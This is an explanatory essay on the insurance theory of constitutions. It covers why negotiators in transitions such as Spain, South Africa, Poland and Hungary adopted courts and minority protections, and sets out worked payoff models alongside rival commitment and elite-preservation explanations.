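# The insurance theory of constitutions: why parties to a negotiated transition protect future losers, and when the protection lasts

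## Negotiated transitions and the puzzle of rulers who limit themselves

According to the insurance theory of constitutions, the people who write constitutions limit government because they may be out of government later. The American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg gave the theory its best-known form in the early 2000s. It applies most naturally to countries where a dictatorship or one-party state gives way by agreement. The old rulers still control the army and the ministries, their opponents can mobilise mass protests, and nobody can confidently predict who will win the coming election. Negotiations under these conditions have produced strong courts, electoral rules that favour small parties, and vetoes for minorities. Some of these protections still work decades later, while others lasted only until one party won enough seats to remove them.

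### What makes a transition negotiated

A negotiated transition is a change of regime that the old rulers and their opponents agree on, with neither side defeated outright. Most examples date from the last quarter of the twentieth century, when more than thirty countries in southern Europe, Latin America, East Asia and Eastern Europe moved from authoritarian rule to elected government. In *How Countries Democratize*, Huntington (1991) sorted 35 cases, some of them unfinished at the time, by who took the lead. The regime's own leaders took the lead in sixteen. Brazil is the standard example. President Ernesto Geisel wanted change to be "gradual, slow, and sure", and the government never seriously lost control of the process, which ran from 1973 to 1989. In six cases the opposition took the lead and the regime fell, as in Portugal in 1974 and Romania in 1989. In two, Grenada and Panama, foreign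 troops removed the rulers. In the remaining eleven, government and opposition acted together, most clearly in Poland, Czechoslovakia, Uruguay and South Korea.

The route matters because it determines what the departing side can demand. Outgoing military rulers nearly always wanted freedom from prosecution and continued autonomy for the armed forces. In Brazil and Peru the generals dominated the process, and civilian politicians had little choice but to accept these demands. In Greece and Argentina, where military defeat had brought down the regime, civilian leaders rejected the same demands outright, and the officers who had governed later went to prison. In Uruguay the two sides were closer to equal, so they bargained, and the military modified its demands. Each side needs the other's agreement only when their power is roughly equal, because a conqueror or revolutionary government need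 not concede anything to the defeated, and a regime that reforms from above can largely set its own terms.

In Huntington's account, such a balance typically develops after a government loosens its controls and loses some authority. The opposition grows and expects to bring the government down soon, and the government hits back. Leaders on both sides then realize that the opposition cannot overthrow the regime, and that the regime can go on repressing only by risking splits in its own ranks, a takeover by hard-liners and the loss of its standing abroad. South Korea reached this point in 1987, when protest spread to the middle class and the ruling party's new candidate, Roh Tae Woo, reversed policy and negotiated. In Chile, which never reached it, the opposition held monthly days of protest from May 1983, but the police broke them up, a national strike in October 1984 ended in bloodshed, and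 General Augusto Pinochet kept to the timetable his regime had set in 1980.

No side in these transitions starts out wanting democracy. Karl (1991), in *Getting to Democracy*, calls it a second-best option that people settle for when they lack the strength to impose a restoration or a revolution. They accept a contest in which the loser of one round can still win a later one. Once talks begin, the negotiators come to depend on each other, because hard-liners on one side and radicals on the other are ready to oust them if the talks fail.

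A negotiated transition rests on a pact, a set of written or unwritten agreements. Karl finds four kinds of bargain in most pacts. Soldiers and civilians agree on amnesty and the army's future privileges. Politicians agree on the rules of competition, such as how to count votes and whether to have a presidential or parliamentary government. A third bargain covers property and labour, and a fourth covers religious or ethnic divisions where a country has them. The insurance theory is mainly about the rules of competition and the limits on whoever wins, though the bargains affect one another.

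Pacts have an undemocratic side, as scholars who study them have long acknowledged. The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter defined a pact in 1986 as an arrangement among a "select set of actors" who narrow the agenda, divide the benefits proportionally and exclude outsiders from decisions. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, allow that a pact may include some undemocratic constraints for a short period around the first election, but warn that power-sharing that lasts too long might shut new groups out of politics.

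Scholars disagree about how many countries fit this picture. Huntington classified Poland and South Africa as cases of joint change and Spain and Hungary as cases of change from above, but he conceded that the line between the two is "fuzzy" and that almost every transition involved some negotiation. The insurance theory needs only a narrower test of whether the old rulers and their opponents both helped shape the new rules. Spain and Hungary pass that test, as do Poland and South Africa. Spain's government got its way on procedure and resisted the opposition's demand for a provisional government and a clean break, but it still had to negotiate with the opposition over the constitution itself.

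McFaul (2002) raises a more damaging objection in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*. He counted only eight liberal democracies among the 28 states, most of them new, that had abandoned communism, and most of the eight had not become democratic through compromise between equals. The stronger side usually imposed the new regime, which was a democracy if committed democrats were stronger and a dictatorship if the old rulers were. Evenly matched forces tended to produce long confrontations and unstable regimes, and at worst civil war. McFaul adds that earlier scholars had studied the stalemates that ended in democracy and set aside those that did not, such as Angola's, which had gone on for decades.

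Rough equality of power gives both sides a reason to talk, but it can also lead each to think that one more push will win. The cases in which the sides struck a bargain that held are therefore a selected group, and poor evidence that balanced power generally leads to bargains. They can still show what people put into a bargain once they have decided to make one.

### The protections and their names

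Older democratic doctrine allowed few limits on an elected majority. As Ginsburg recounts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, early democrats saw kings and churches as the danger and wanted parliament to be supreme. The English jurist Albert Dicey described this supremacy as Parliament's right to "make or unmake any law whatever". Fascist governments that came to power through elections in Europe changed many minds, and after 1945 constitutional drafters began to seek protection against majorities too.

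The basic device is entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. The United States Congress can repeal a tax by simple majorities, but a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both houses and then approval by three quarters of the states. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act is not entrenched, so an ordinary majority can amend it, although Ginsburg notes that politicians find such laws harder to change than routine legislation.

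A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, often two thirds. A party with 60 of 100 seats can pass a budget alone, but it cannot amend the constitution if amendments require 67 votes. A minority veto is a rule that lets a group smaller than half block a decision. Any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a substantive resolution that the other fourteen members support. A two-thirds rule also creates a minority veto, because any group with more than a third of the votes can block a decision.

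Judicial review is the power of a court to annul laws or government acts that conflict with the constitution. The United States Supreme Court established it at the federal level in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, although the text of the Constitution does not mention it. Nearly three quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for it, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg's *Models of Constitutional Review*, and many of those are in countries that are not democracies.

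In the American system, any court may exercise this power. A constitutional court is a separate court with sole or final authority to exercise it, on the model that the jurist Hans Kelsen devised for Austria in 1920. New democracies have a particular reason to prefer a separate court, because the old regime trained and promoted the ordinary judges. *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* (2023) counts no more than nine countries with a court of this type in 1974 and 82 by 2019.

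Proportional representation is an electoral system that gives each party a share of seats close to its share of votes. A party with 20 percent of the vote gets about 20 seats in a chamber of 100, but under single-member districts it might get almost none if its voters are thinly spread.

The last term is the sunset clause, a provision that ends on a fixed date or after a specified event unless renewed. Colombia's two main parties made a time-limited deal of this sort at the end of the 1950s, settling in advance who would hold the presidency and other offices. Karl gives its length as 18 years.

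### Four countries

Four negotiated transitions supply most of the case evidence on these devices.

Between General Francisco Franco's death in November 1975 and the new constitution of December 1978, reformers from inside Spain's dictatorship, led by Adolfo Suárez, negotiated with the socialists, communists and regional parties that Franco had outlawed. The reformers feared a purge from the left as well as a revolt by the army and the Francoist old guard, while the opposition feared a coup or a reform that stopped halfway.

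From 1990 to 1996, South Africa's white-minority National Party government, led by F. W. de Klerk, negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC), led by Nelson Mandela. The National Party feared retribution and permanent exclusion once the black majority could vote, and the ANC feared that the white minority would keep a hold on the state even after losing an election.

In early 1989, Poland's communist government under General Wojciech Jaruzelski negotiated with Solidarity, the trade union turned opposition movement it had earlier banned. The communists feared strikes and an economic decline they could no longer manage alone, and Solidarity feared another crackdown like the martial law of 1981.

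In Hungary, reform-minded leaders of the ruling communist party negotiated through the summer of 1989 with an alliance of new and revived opposition parties. The communists feared a collapse that would leave them no place in politics. The opposition was small and short of money, and it feared that the ruling party would use its head start to win the first free vote.

### Why bind yourself, and why stay bound

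In each of these countries, people with the power to write the rules adopted rules that could later bind them. One explanation is that constitutions exist to protect citizens, who employ politicians as their agents and rely on a court to check that the agents keep to their contract. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, thinks this describes what a constitution ought to do but does not explain why anyone writes one that way. Politicians do the drafting, and because millions of citizens cannot easily organise to watch them, the drafters will look after their own interests. Why, then, would they give judges the power to annul laws they may soon pass themselves?

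Ginsburg's answer is that drafters who may lose the coming election want some protection from whoever wins it. Huntington used similar reasoning when he advised reformers in outgoing governments during the period. He told them that if the talks succeeded, "you very probably will be in the opposition", so their prime concern should be guarantees for the opposition and for groups tied to the old government, such as the military. Everything else, he wrote, was negotiable.

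That deals with the day of signing but not the day after the election, when the uncertainty has gone and one of the signatories is in office. Ginsburg acknowledges this difficulty, noting that every party at the drafting table prefers a bargain that will hold, including a party that would try to defect from it after winning. Thomas Hobbes stated the general problem in 1651. He argued that a ruler bound only to himself is not bound at all, because a ruler who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him.

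Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that constitutional lawyers have almost entirely ignored this second problem. They like to compare a constitution to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but it is not obvious what serves as the ropes in politics. The usual answer is courts. Levinson replies that this leaves unexplained why, in the words of the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

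Ginsburg has a partial defence. Constitutions are hard to amend, and tampering with a court is politically damaging, so a later winner may leave both alone. But amendment gets easier the more seats the winner holds, and tampering is damaging only if someone is able and willing to punish the winner for it. After a landslide, both obstacles can almost disappear.

James Madison, the chief designer of the United States Constitution, feared that written rights would be only "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He hoped instead to distribute power so that the right people would have an interest in defending the rules. Levinson points out that Madison never explained why a majority able to ignore a list of rights could not change this structure too.

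The reason parties agree to protections when they make a constitution may be quite different from the reason a later winner, who no longer needs those protections, leaves them in place. The insurance theory was developed to explain the first. It could be entirely right about why drafters wanted a strong court without explaining why a government twenty years later obeyed that court or crippled it.

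A count of constitutions that provide for judicial review measures only adoption, not whether the provisions take effect or last. Ginsburg notes that Cambodia, Ethiopia and Eritrea all adopted such provisions in the 1990s, then left them unimplemented for several years. Czechoslovakia opened a constitutional court in 1921 and Spain did so in 1933, but the Spanish court was gone by 1939 and the Czechoslovak one by 1948. A successful negotiated transition did not rule out later threats either. Poland and Hungary were long considered the most durable democracies in their region, as Bunce observes in *The Political Transition*, but right-wing populist parties later mounted a major challenge to democratic politics in both countries.

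## The insurance explanation: protection bought by those who may lose

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what rules for collective decisions a selfish person would choose before knowing which decisions would come up. Such a person can't tell which votes will go their way, and so expects to win some and lose some. A rule that requires more people to agree makes measures that hurt this person less likely to pass, but it also means more time and haggling. The sensible choice is the rule that keeps the combined burden of harmful measures and bargaining lowest. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that should be a bare majority, and they expected people to want stricter rules for the most damaging decisions, such as those that take away property or rights.

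In this account, people agree on fair rules out of self-interest, just as players can agree on the rules of a game before it starts, when no one knows whom a given rule will favour. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their reasoning fails where classes, races or religious groups reliably vote as blocs and one of them can already see that it will win. That group would never accept equal rules on selfish grounds alone. This warning bears directly on negotiated transitions.

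Politicians at a constitutional negotiation usually know more than Buchanan and Tullock's chooser and less than such a dominant group. They have a rough idea of their own support and can guess their chances of winning elections. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, argues that politicians in office will accept independent judges if they expect elections to continue and do not expect to keep winning them. Otherwise, they will prefer judges they can influence.

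Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, and judges who decided politically sensitive cases the way the opposition wanted tended to have worse careers. Later events fit the insurance theory less well. When the party took back the government in 1996, it could no longer count on winning, which gave it a new reason to loosen its control over judges, but the controls stayed as tight as before.

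Ginsburg moved the argument from ordinary politics to the writing of constitutions, which he treats as a two-stage game. The drafters first choose the institutions, then compete in an election whose outcome depends partly on those institutions and partly on luck. The winners govern. A drafter who expects to win wants few limits on the government, while one who expects to lose wants somewhere to challenge it, such as a court.

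### The price of a court

In Ginsburg's model, drafters adopt judicial review if and only if the probability of losing the election times the average cost of losing exceeds the "agency costs" of judicial review. Judges are in effect agents whom the drafters cannot fully control, and the agency costs are whatever those judges stop the drafters from doing when the drafters govern. These costs are the insurance premium, and the probability of losing times the cost of losing is the demand for insurance.

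Suppose a party puts its possible losses in arbitrary units, as follows.

| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| The party governs | 0 | 10 |
| The party is out of government | 50 | 20 |

The court saves the party 30 if it loses the election and costs it 10 if it wins. If *p* is the chance of losing, the court is worth having when 30*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which is true once *p* passes 25 percent. (Putting the same numbers straight into the inequality gives 20 percent, because 50*p* exceeds 10 from that point. The true threshold is higher mainly because the court removes only part of the loss.)

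If both losses double, to 100 without a court and 40 with one, and the premium stays at 10, the court saves 60 and the threshold falls to 10/70, or about 14 percent. A party with an 80 percent chance of winning would reject the court under the original losses but accept it under the doubled ones.

People who buy fire insurance are usually risk-averse. They pay somewhat more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous one. Ginsburg argues that political parties need not be risk-averse. A risk-averse party would prefer a guaranteed year in office to a one-in-four chance of four years, while a risk-neutral party would be indifferent between them. But a risk-neutral party with a one-in-four chance of winning still has reason to want a court, because it will probably be out of power.

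In the worked example, a party with a 70 percent chance of winning wants a court even without risk aversion, because the court saves a loser three times what a winner gives up. That assumption seems fair for imprisonment or confiscation, which typically hurt the victim more than they help the government, but less obviously so for a dispute over tax rates. If a court took from winners exactly what it gave to losers, the threshold would be 50 percent, and a party favoured to win would want a court only if it was risk-averse.

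Ginsburg calls judicial review "cheap minoritarianism" because a handful of judges can protect a minority at much lower running cost than a second chamber of parliament. The savings are probably a small part of the attraction, since politicians care more about what a protection stops them from doing. But a court may also restrict them less, because it steps in only when someone brings a case, whereas a second chamber or a minority veto can hold up every bill.

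This calculation covers only one party, and a constitution needs at least two. When one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, the underdog wants the court and the favourite does not, but the underdog can refuse to sign without it. If the talks collapse, the favourite may lose far more than a premium of 10. Ginsburg compares this to two traders who do not trust each other and can do business only if someone insures the deal.

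His extreme case is South Korea in 1987, where three parties negotiated the constitution and none could predict that it would win the legislature. They agreed on a constitutional court. In China in the 1940s, negotiators from the Nationalists, the Communists and other parties discussed a fairly powerful court on the American model, open to ordinary citizens. The Communists then withdrew, and the Nationalists adopted a more limited form of review. This is what the theory predicts, although the Communists' withdrawal was not the only change, since a civil war was also under way.

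### What losers stand to lose

Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three things that politicians may want to insure: their power, their policies and their personal safety. Insurance of power preserves a real chance of returning to office. A court can protect that chance by stopping a new government from redrawing electoral districts, shutting down newspapers or banning its main rival. Insurance of policy protects what a party achieved while it governed, such as a land reform or a guarantee of private property. Personal insurance protects former leaders from prison, exile and other revenge. Dixon and Ginsburg regard lasting exclusion from power and personal retaliation as more immediate dangers to departing politicians than the reversal of their policies.

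A single device may cover one of these but not the others. Proportional representation can keep a defeated party in parliament without keeping its leader out of prison. A court can in principle help with all three, but independent judges who would protect former rulers from invented charges offer little protection to a general who really did order killings. This may be one reason departing soldiers ask for an amnesty as well as fair trials.

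The demand for insurance is the probability of losing multiplied by the harm a loss would do. That harm also differs from country to country, but research on the theory has mostly neglected it. Scholars have usually measured demand by how competitive elections are, which reflects only the probability of losing.

Suppose two governments each have a 30 percent chance of losing the next election. In one country, defeated ministers return to the back benches, a loss of 20. In the other, they go to prison, a loss of 200. Demand is 6 in the first country and 60 in the second, though a measure of electoral competition alone would be the same for both. If defeat means prison, even a government with a 5 percent chance of losing has a demand of 10, which is higher than in the first country. Demand is low when a loss is likely but trivial, or when it would be terrible but hardly anyone thinks it can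 happen.

Politicians cannot know these quantities exactly, but they can see what happened to their predecessors. If half of a country's former presidents ended up in jail or exile, the current one has reason to worry about the succession even when the polls look good.

The premium, meaning the limits a party accepts on its own power while it governs, also varies and is much harder to measure. Governments dislike some adverse rulings but quietly welcome others that let them blame the court for ending an unpopular policy. A court whose judges lean towards one party constrains the other party more when it governs and protects it less when it does not. Where politicians see each election as a fight for survival, a government may regard a hostile court as part of the threat. Fear of losing would then give it a reason to attack the court, the opposite of what the simple theory implies.

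### Why the next winner might obey

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, uses a repeated game between the same parties to explain why the winner continues to obey. The title comes from Robert Bolt's play about Thomas More. More's son-in-law says he would cut down every law in England to get at the Devil, and More asks him where he will hide when the Devil turns round on him.

In the game, competing parties use an independent court to restrain each other. The governing party accepts rulings that go against it because it expects the same restraint from its rival after the next change of government. If it stops obeying, it can expect its rival to stop too. Stephenson finds that support for the court lasts only if the judges' doctrine is moderate enough and the parties face enough competition, are risk-averse enough, and care enough about the future.

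In a simplified version with the earlier numbers, obeying the court lowers the governing party's payoff by 10 each term, and one act of defiance destroys the court permanently. Defiance gains the party 10 now, but in every later term the party loses the court's average value to it, 30*p* − 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is again the party's chance of being out of government.

At even odds, that average value is 10 a term, and the party will obey if it counts each term as at least half as important as the one before. With a 30 percent chance of losing, the court is worth only 2 a term, and each term must count for at least 83 percent as much as the one before. If the chance of losing is 25 percent or below, the party won't obey, however much it values future terms. Both parties have to find obedience worthwhile, so each one's chance of winning must be below 75 percent.

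Moderate doctrine matters for a similar reason. If the judges became more intrusive and took 20 a term from the government without protecting the opposition any better, then even at equal odds each term would have to count for 80 percent as much as the last. Risk-averse parties, however, value the court more than these averages suggest, so they need less patience.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, had already offered an explanation of this kind, based on parties alternating in power. They used it to compare federal judges in the United States with Japanese judges in the 1920s and from 1950 to 1990.

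Such an arrangement is self-enforcing because each side obeys for its own benefit. It lasts only while the governing party believes it might lose. A party that thinks it has found a way to win every election has no reason to keep obeying. Neither does a party that expects a coup before the next vote, because there may be no later period in opposition for the arrangement to protect.

Governments may have other reasons to leave a court alone. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, argues that legislators judge a court by its decisions as a whole because they can seldom punish a single ruling. They can add judges, cut the court's funding or narrow its jurisdiction, but these measures affect more than the ruling they dislike. Legislators should attack only when the harm from unwelcome decisions exceeds the value of welcome ones plus the political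 damage from the attack.

Whittington lists managing electoral uncertainty as only one of the ways a friendly court helps a government. The court can also reveal how a law works in practice, stabilise policy and discipline other politicians. Suppose unwelcome rulings do a government 10 units of harm, welcome ones bring it 4 units of benefit, and attacking the court would do it 8 units of harm. The government leaves the court alone, because the 10 units it would save by attacking are fewer than the 12 it would lose (4 + 8). After a landslide, with the opposition too weak to make trouble, an attack might do the government only 3 units of harm. It would then lose 7 units in total and gain by attacking.

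### Where the analogy breaks

Constitutional protection differs from ordinary insurance because no outside insurer provides it. When a house burns down, the insurance company pays from premiums collected from thousands of customers, and it neither started the fire nor gains from it. When a party loses an election and asks a court for protection, the party that beat it must accept limits on its own power. The loser is likely to need the most protection when the winner has a large majority, which is also when the winner is best able to refuse those limits.

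The premium also differs from that of ordinary insurance. A householder pays it every year, while a party has to accept limits on its power only if it wins. Each party is therefore both customer and insurer, and the election decides which role it ends up in. The arrangement is closer to a promise between neighbours to help rebuild whichever house burns down, except that the election leaves the winner much more powerful than the loser.

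Ginsburg accepts that the protection is imperfect, but points out that commercial insurers also go bankrupt and that incomplete protection is still worth something. That is right, but unreliable protection appeals to fewer parties. If the party in the first example would always obey the court but expects its rival to obey only half the time, the court saves it 15 instead of 30. The threshold then rises from 25 to 40 percent, so some parties that would have accepted a reliable court will reject an unreliable one.

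Refusing a claim can hurt a government. When Boris Yeltsin got rid of Russia's first Constitutional Court, Ginsburg notes, people abroad began to see him as a kind of dictator. He was evidently willing to accept the damage to his reputation. Taiwan's Nationalist government seems to have suffered very little for ignoring its constitutional court, the Council of Grand Justices. The court ruled in 1960 that the executive should hand over the administration of the courts to the judicial branch, and the executive ignored the ruling for twenty years.

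The Council had already been punished for ruling against the legislature, and afterwards it was mostly quiet. More generally, judges on a new court may have to avoid confrontation in its early years, before people are used to obeying their rulings, so their protection is weakest at about the time when the first losers need it. Caution may help the court survive to protect later losers, but it does little for the drafters who hoped to be protected themselves.

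A court is more like the assessor who decides whether an insurance claim is valid than the company that pays it, and a government may capture the court. Verdugo (2019), in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance*, describes how this happened in Bolivia, where the government of Evo Morales dismantled the 2009 constitution's protections for future electoral losers with the help of the Constitutional Court. Attacking judges can damage a government politically, but that does not protect losers when the judges are on the government's side.

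A court can be independent of the current government and still be poor insurance. *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) argues that much of the damage courts do to democracy comes from selection rules that concentrate the choice of judges in one actor or group. Ginsburg observes that drafters find a court more attractive if they expect its judges to be loyal to them. That loyalty makes the court worse insurance for everyone else. A party that fears losing power may therefore care as much about the appointment rules as about the court's formal powers.

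Ordinary insurance can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Ginsburg suggests a political version, in which a party campaigns less hard because defeat has become less frightening. This effect is probably minor, since parties want office for its own sake. A larger difference from ordinary insurance is that the political protection itself can change the odds of losing. A court that protects an opposition's newspapers and right to organise makes the opposition more likely to win the next election, and the present government more likely to need the court's protection.

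### What the theory predicts

The argument yields several predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Courts should be weaker where one party dominates the drafting, because that party expects to govern and wants flexibility. If drafters instead used courts mainly to make their promises believable, the opposite should hold, since small parties need the most reassurance when they face a very large one. A statistical test by Ginsburg on eighteen countries favours the insurance prediction.
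2. The details of the court should follow the same pattern. Where power is divided, Ginsburg expects drafters to let more people bring cases, give judges longer terms and allow them to publish dissenting opinions.
3. When the odds of defeat are equal, protection should be stronger where defeat is more dangerous.
4. Within a single negotiation, the parties that expect to lose should ask for the most protection. If the forecasts change while the talks are still going on, so should the demands.
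5. Parties should ask for the kind of protection that fits their fear. Leaders worried about prosecution should care most about amnesties and impartial judges, and small parties worried about disappearing from parliament should care most about the electoral system.
6. After adoption, a court should lose independence if one party becomes dominant, and gain it if a dominant party starts to slip.

Scholars disagree about how far these predictions apply outside settled democracies. Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for judicial review, but Davis (2024) argues in *The “Case” for Independent Courts* that autocrats become more willing to tolerate or create independent courts when they see a higher risk of losing office. *Judges and Politicians* sets out a theory in which competition instead reduces judicial independence in regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian,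 because weak rulers need obedient courts more than strong ones do. This is awkward for the insurance theory, since a country in the middle of a negotiated transition is often a regime of this kind. One possible answer is that rulers who can still rig the contest will use the courts to do so, and will consider insurance only after they give up hope of controlling the result.

All these predictions depend on what politicians believed before the vote, which may be quite different from what happened. The theory allows for an overconfident party that seeks too little protection and later regrets it, but it would be seriously weakened if parties that privately expected to lose regularly showed no interest in protecting themselves. Opinion polls, minutes of the talks and private letters from before the election are therefore better evidence than the finished constitution. A researcher who infers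 from a strong court that its drafters feared losing has already assumed that the theory is true.

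## Rival explanations: commitment, elite preservation and imported ideas

Fear of losing the next election is only one reason to write a strong court into a constitution. A party certain of victory may offer a strong court so that a nervous opponent will sign. An elite that sees its support shrinking may want important decisions in the hands of judges who think as it does. Drafters with little time may copy what worked in Germany. These explanations overlap with the insurance theory, and scholars have cited the same reforms as evidence for different theories.

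### Limits as the price of agreement

The commitment explanation began with ordinary laws. In 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner asked why legislators tolerate judges they cannot control. They argued that legislators benefit from independent courts because interest groups pay more, through lobbying, for laws that will last. If dairy farmers expect obedient judges to gut a subsidy worth 10 million a year when the government changes in two years, they will spend at most 20 million to get it. If they expect independent judges to enforce it as written for ten years, they might spend up to 100 million.

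Ginsburg objects that the next legislature can repeal the subsidy, and that it also sets the judges' salaries and budgets. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) argue in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains* that Landes and Posner ignore collective action problems. Legislators as a group may benefit from a reputation for making deals that last, but each legislator still gains by breaking the deals that hurt his or her own supporters.

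The argument works better for constitutions, which are harder to repeal. Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, describes research by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast on early capitalist Europe. In their account, legal limits on rulers made it easier for the state to borrow by reassuring lenders that it would not seize their money.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) apply this reasoning to transitions in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*. They start from the finding that most democratic constitutions fail, with an estimated half-life of sixteen years for those adopted between 1789 and 2005. They argue that a constitution survives only if it is self-enforcing for everyone with the power to overthrow it. Many successful transitions therefore included countermajoritarian rules, which stop an elected majority from always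 getting its way. For instance, an electoral map may give extra seats to the old elite's districts, or an upper chamber may represent regions instead of people.

The following invented payoffs show how such a bargain could work between an old elite with allies in the army and a majority certain to win every election.

| | Old elite | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited majority rule | 20 | 80 |
| Majority rule with an upper chamber | 45 | 55 |
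| Coup | 40 | 10 |

Under unlimited majority rule, the elite does better by launching a coup, which leaves the majority with 10. The upper chamber reduces the majority's payoff from 80 to 55, but it gives the elite 45, slightly more than a coup would. The majority accepts the chamber because the realistic alternative is a coup. Both sides in this example already know who will win the vote.

The majority needs a threat of its own. Suppose a coup would be worth 60 to the elite, but the prospect of mass strikes reduces that to 40. Without that prospect, the elite will attack even with the chamber in place. Alberts and her co-authors call this a reciprocal ability to impose costs. The elite's protection also lasts only as long as its own threat does. Once the army has lost interest in politics and a coup is worth only 5, the majority can abolish the chamber, and the elite will accept getting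 20.

Protection of this kind goes to whoever can do the most damage, who may not be the people who most need it. A small ethnic minority that has no soldiers and cannot strike has nothing to bargain with. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) warns against treating all countermajoritarian institutions alike, since some limits on majorities are essential to democracy and others subvert it. Rodriguez and Weingast's *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025) takes up the complaint that the American constitution subverts democracy, as its subtitle about learning to "love our anti-democratic constitution" suggests.

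Ginsburg's theory already includes part of the commitment explanation, because a weaker party that can walk out of the talks can insist on a court. The two explanations make different predictions when the winner is known in advance. A certain winner doesn't need insurance, but it still has a reason to commit itself to limits if the loser can disrupt the transition.

### Courts as a refuge for declining elites

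Ran Hirschl, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, first set out the main alternative in 2000, in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization*, drawing on Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. In his account, which he calls "hegemonic preservation", a group that has long dominated a country's politics and culture sees previously excluded groups gaining influence in parliament. While it still has the votes, it writes rights into the constitution and gives the courts power to enforce them, expecting judges to protect what parliament may soon stop protecting.

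Hirschl describes a coalition of politicians who want to shield their policies from voters, business leaders who want protection for property and free markets, and judges who want more influence and international standing. The timing of reform depends mostly on the politicians, because business leaders and judges would welcome stronger courts at almost any time, whereas politicians must first become willing to give up power.

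According to Hirschl, the strategy is likely when the courts have a reputation for professionalism and impartiality, the established elite largely controls judicial appointments, and judges' rulings predictably match the elite's values. His elites need a court that leans their way but looks neutral, whereas a party insuring itself against an unknown winner needs one that will be fair to whoever is out of office.

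His examples include Mexico and Britain. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party greatly strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994, when its opponents were gaining ground, and lost the presidency in 2000. Britain refused for many years to put the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law. But it promoted the same rights in the constitutions of African colonies it knew it would soon leave, including Nigeria and Kenya, where white settlers and foreign investors had property to protect.

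Expected loss matters in both the insurance and elite preservation theories. In Ginsburg's model, the demand for insurance rises as defeat becomes more likely and is highest when defeat is certain. Uncertainty matters because it gives the other side a reason to agree. If everyone in the earlier worked example knew the result, the certain loser would gain 30 from the court and the certain winner would lose 10, so the winner would refuse unless something else was at stake. Hirschl's elites avoid this problem by acting before the rising groups are strong enough to block them, so his theory requires elites who foresee their loss early enough to act.

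Hirschl accepts that insurance is a "compelling explanation" for judicial review in new democracies, where most of the negotiators are unsure of the future. He offers his own theory mainly for established systems with no change of regime. The two categories overlap, however, because he also treats South Africa's white elite, which was negotiating a transition, as a leading case of elite preservation.

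The more serious objection is that the old elite cannot control judicial appointments indefinitely. Sapir (2009), in *Constitutional revolutions*, points out that politicians in most countries have at least some influence over who becomes a judge. The groups the elite feared will eventually win elections and choose their own judges, who will then hold all the powers the elite created. The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet thinks a displaced coalition can only hope that sympathetic judges will delay and smooth the change. That is much less than lasting dominance, but it may still be worth having, especially for people who need a decade to move their money or rebuild a party.

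### Borrowed models and outside approval

Many lawyers would find all of this too cynical. In the more familiar account, countries limited the power of majorities after 1945 because people came to believe that a real democracy protects rights even against parliament. Hirschl cites the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin as the best-known advocate of this account. Dworkin noted in 1990 that every member of the European Community accepted the need for constitutional rights and judicial review. If this belief moved drafters, their own chances in the next election should have made little difference to what they wrote.

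Drafters can also imitate a foreign design without being strongly convinced of its merits. They often work in a hurry and cannot test their institutions beforehand, so copying a design with a good reputation abroad saves work and lends respectability. They sometimes copy even detailed appointment rules. Bulgaria, South Korea and Mongolia all adopted versions of the Italian scheme, in which the president, parliament and the judiciary each choose a third of the constitutional court. Nearly every post-communist country set up a separate constitutional court, usually modelled on Germany's.

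Governments may also want to please outsiders. Hirschl argues that new democracies dependent on foreign aid and investment are likely to adopt bills of rights and independent courts when Western governments, companies and international bodies press them to. Such reforms can help a country qualify for membership of an economic bloc, and they reassure investors who might otherwise take their money out.

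The influence of imported ideas is hard to tell apart from self-interest. Research by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, which Hirschl also cites, found that new democracies in post-war Europe accepted an international human rights court to lock in democratic practices against later governments. An observer could take this for a wish to join respectable company, but it works much like insurance, because the next government will find an international court harder to capture than a domestic one.

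Hirschl objects mainly that explanations based on ideas cannot account for timing. If Canada adopted its Charter of Rights in 1982 because of lessons learned by 1945, the lessons do not explain the 37-year wait. He makes the same objection to commitment, since a prosperous democracy that had managed without judicial review for generations had evidently found other ways to make its promises believable. Strong rights also do not always go with strong courts. Norway and Sweden were long unenthusiastic about American-style judicial review, and the Netherlands firmly opposed it, without obvious harm to individual freedom.

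Greece, Spain and Portugal all left dictatorship in the mid-1970s with broadly similar legal traditions and the same foreign models to copy. Spain and Portugal, where no single party controlled the process, adopted strong constitutional review, but Greece, where Constantine Karamanlis's New Democracy held over 70 percent of the seats in the assembly, did not. This is some evidence that imitation alone does not explain the choice of court, though three countries are too few to settle much.

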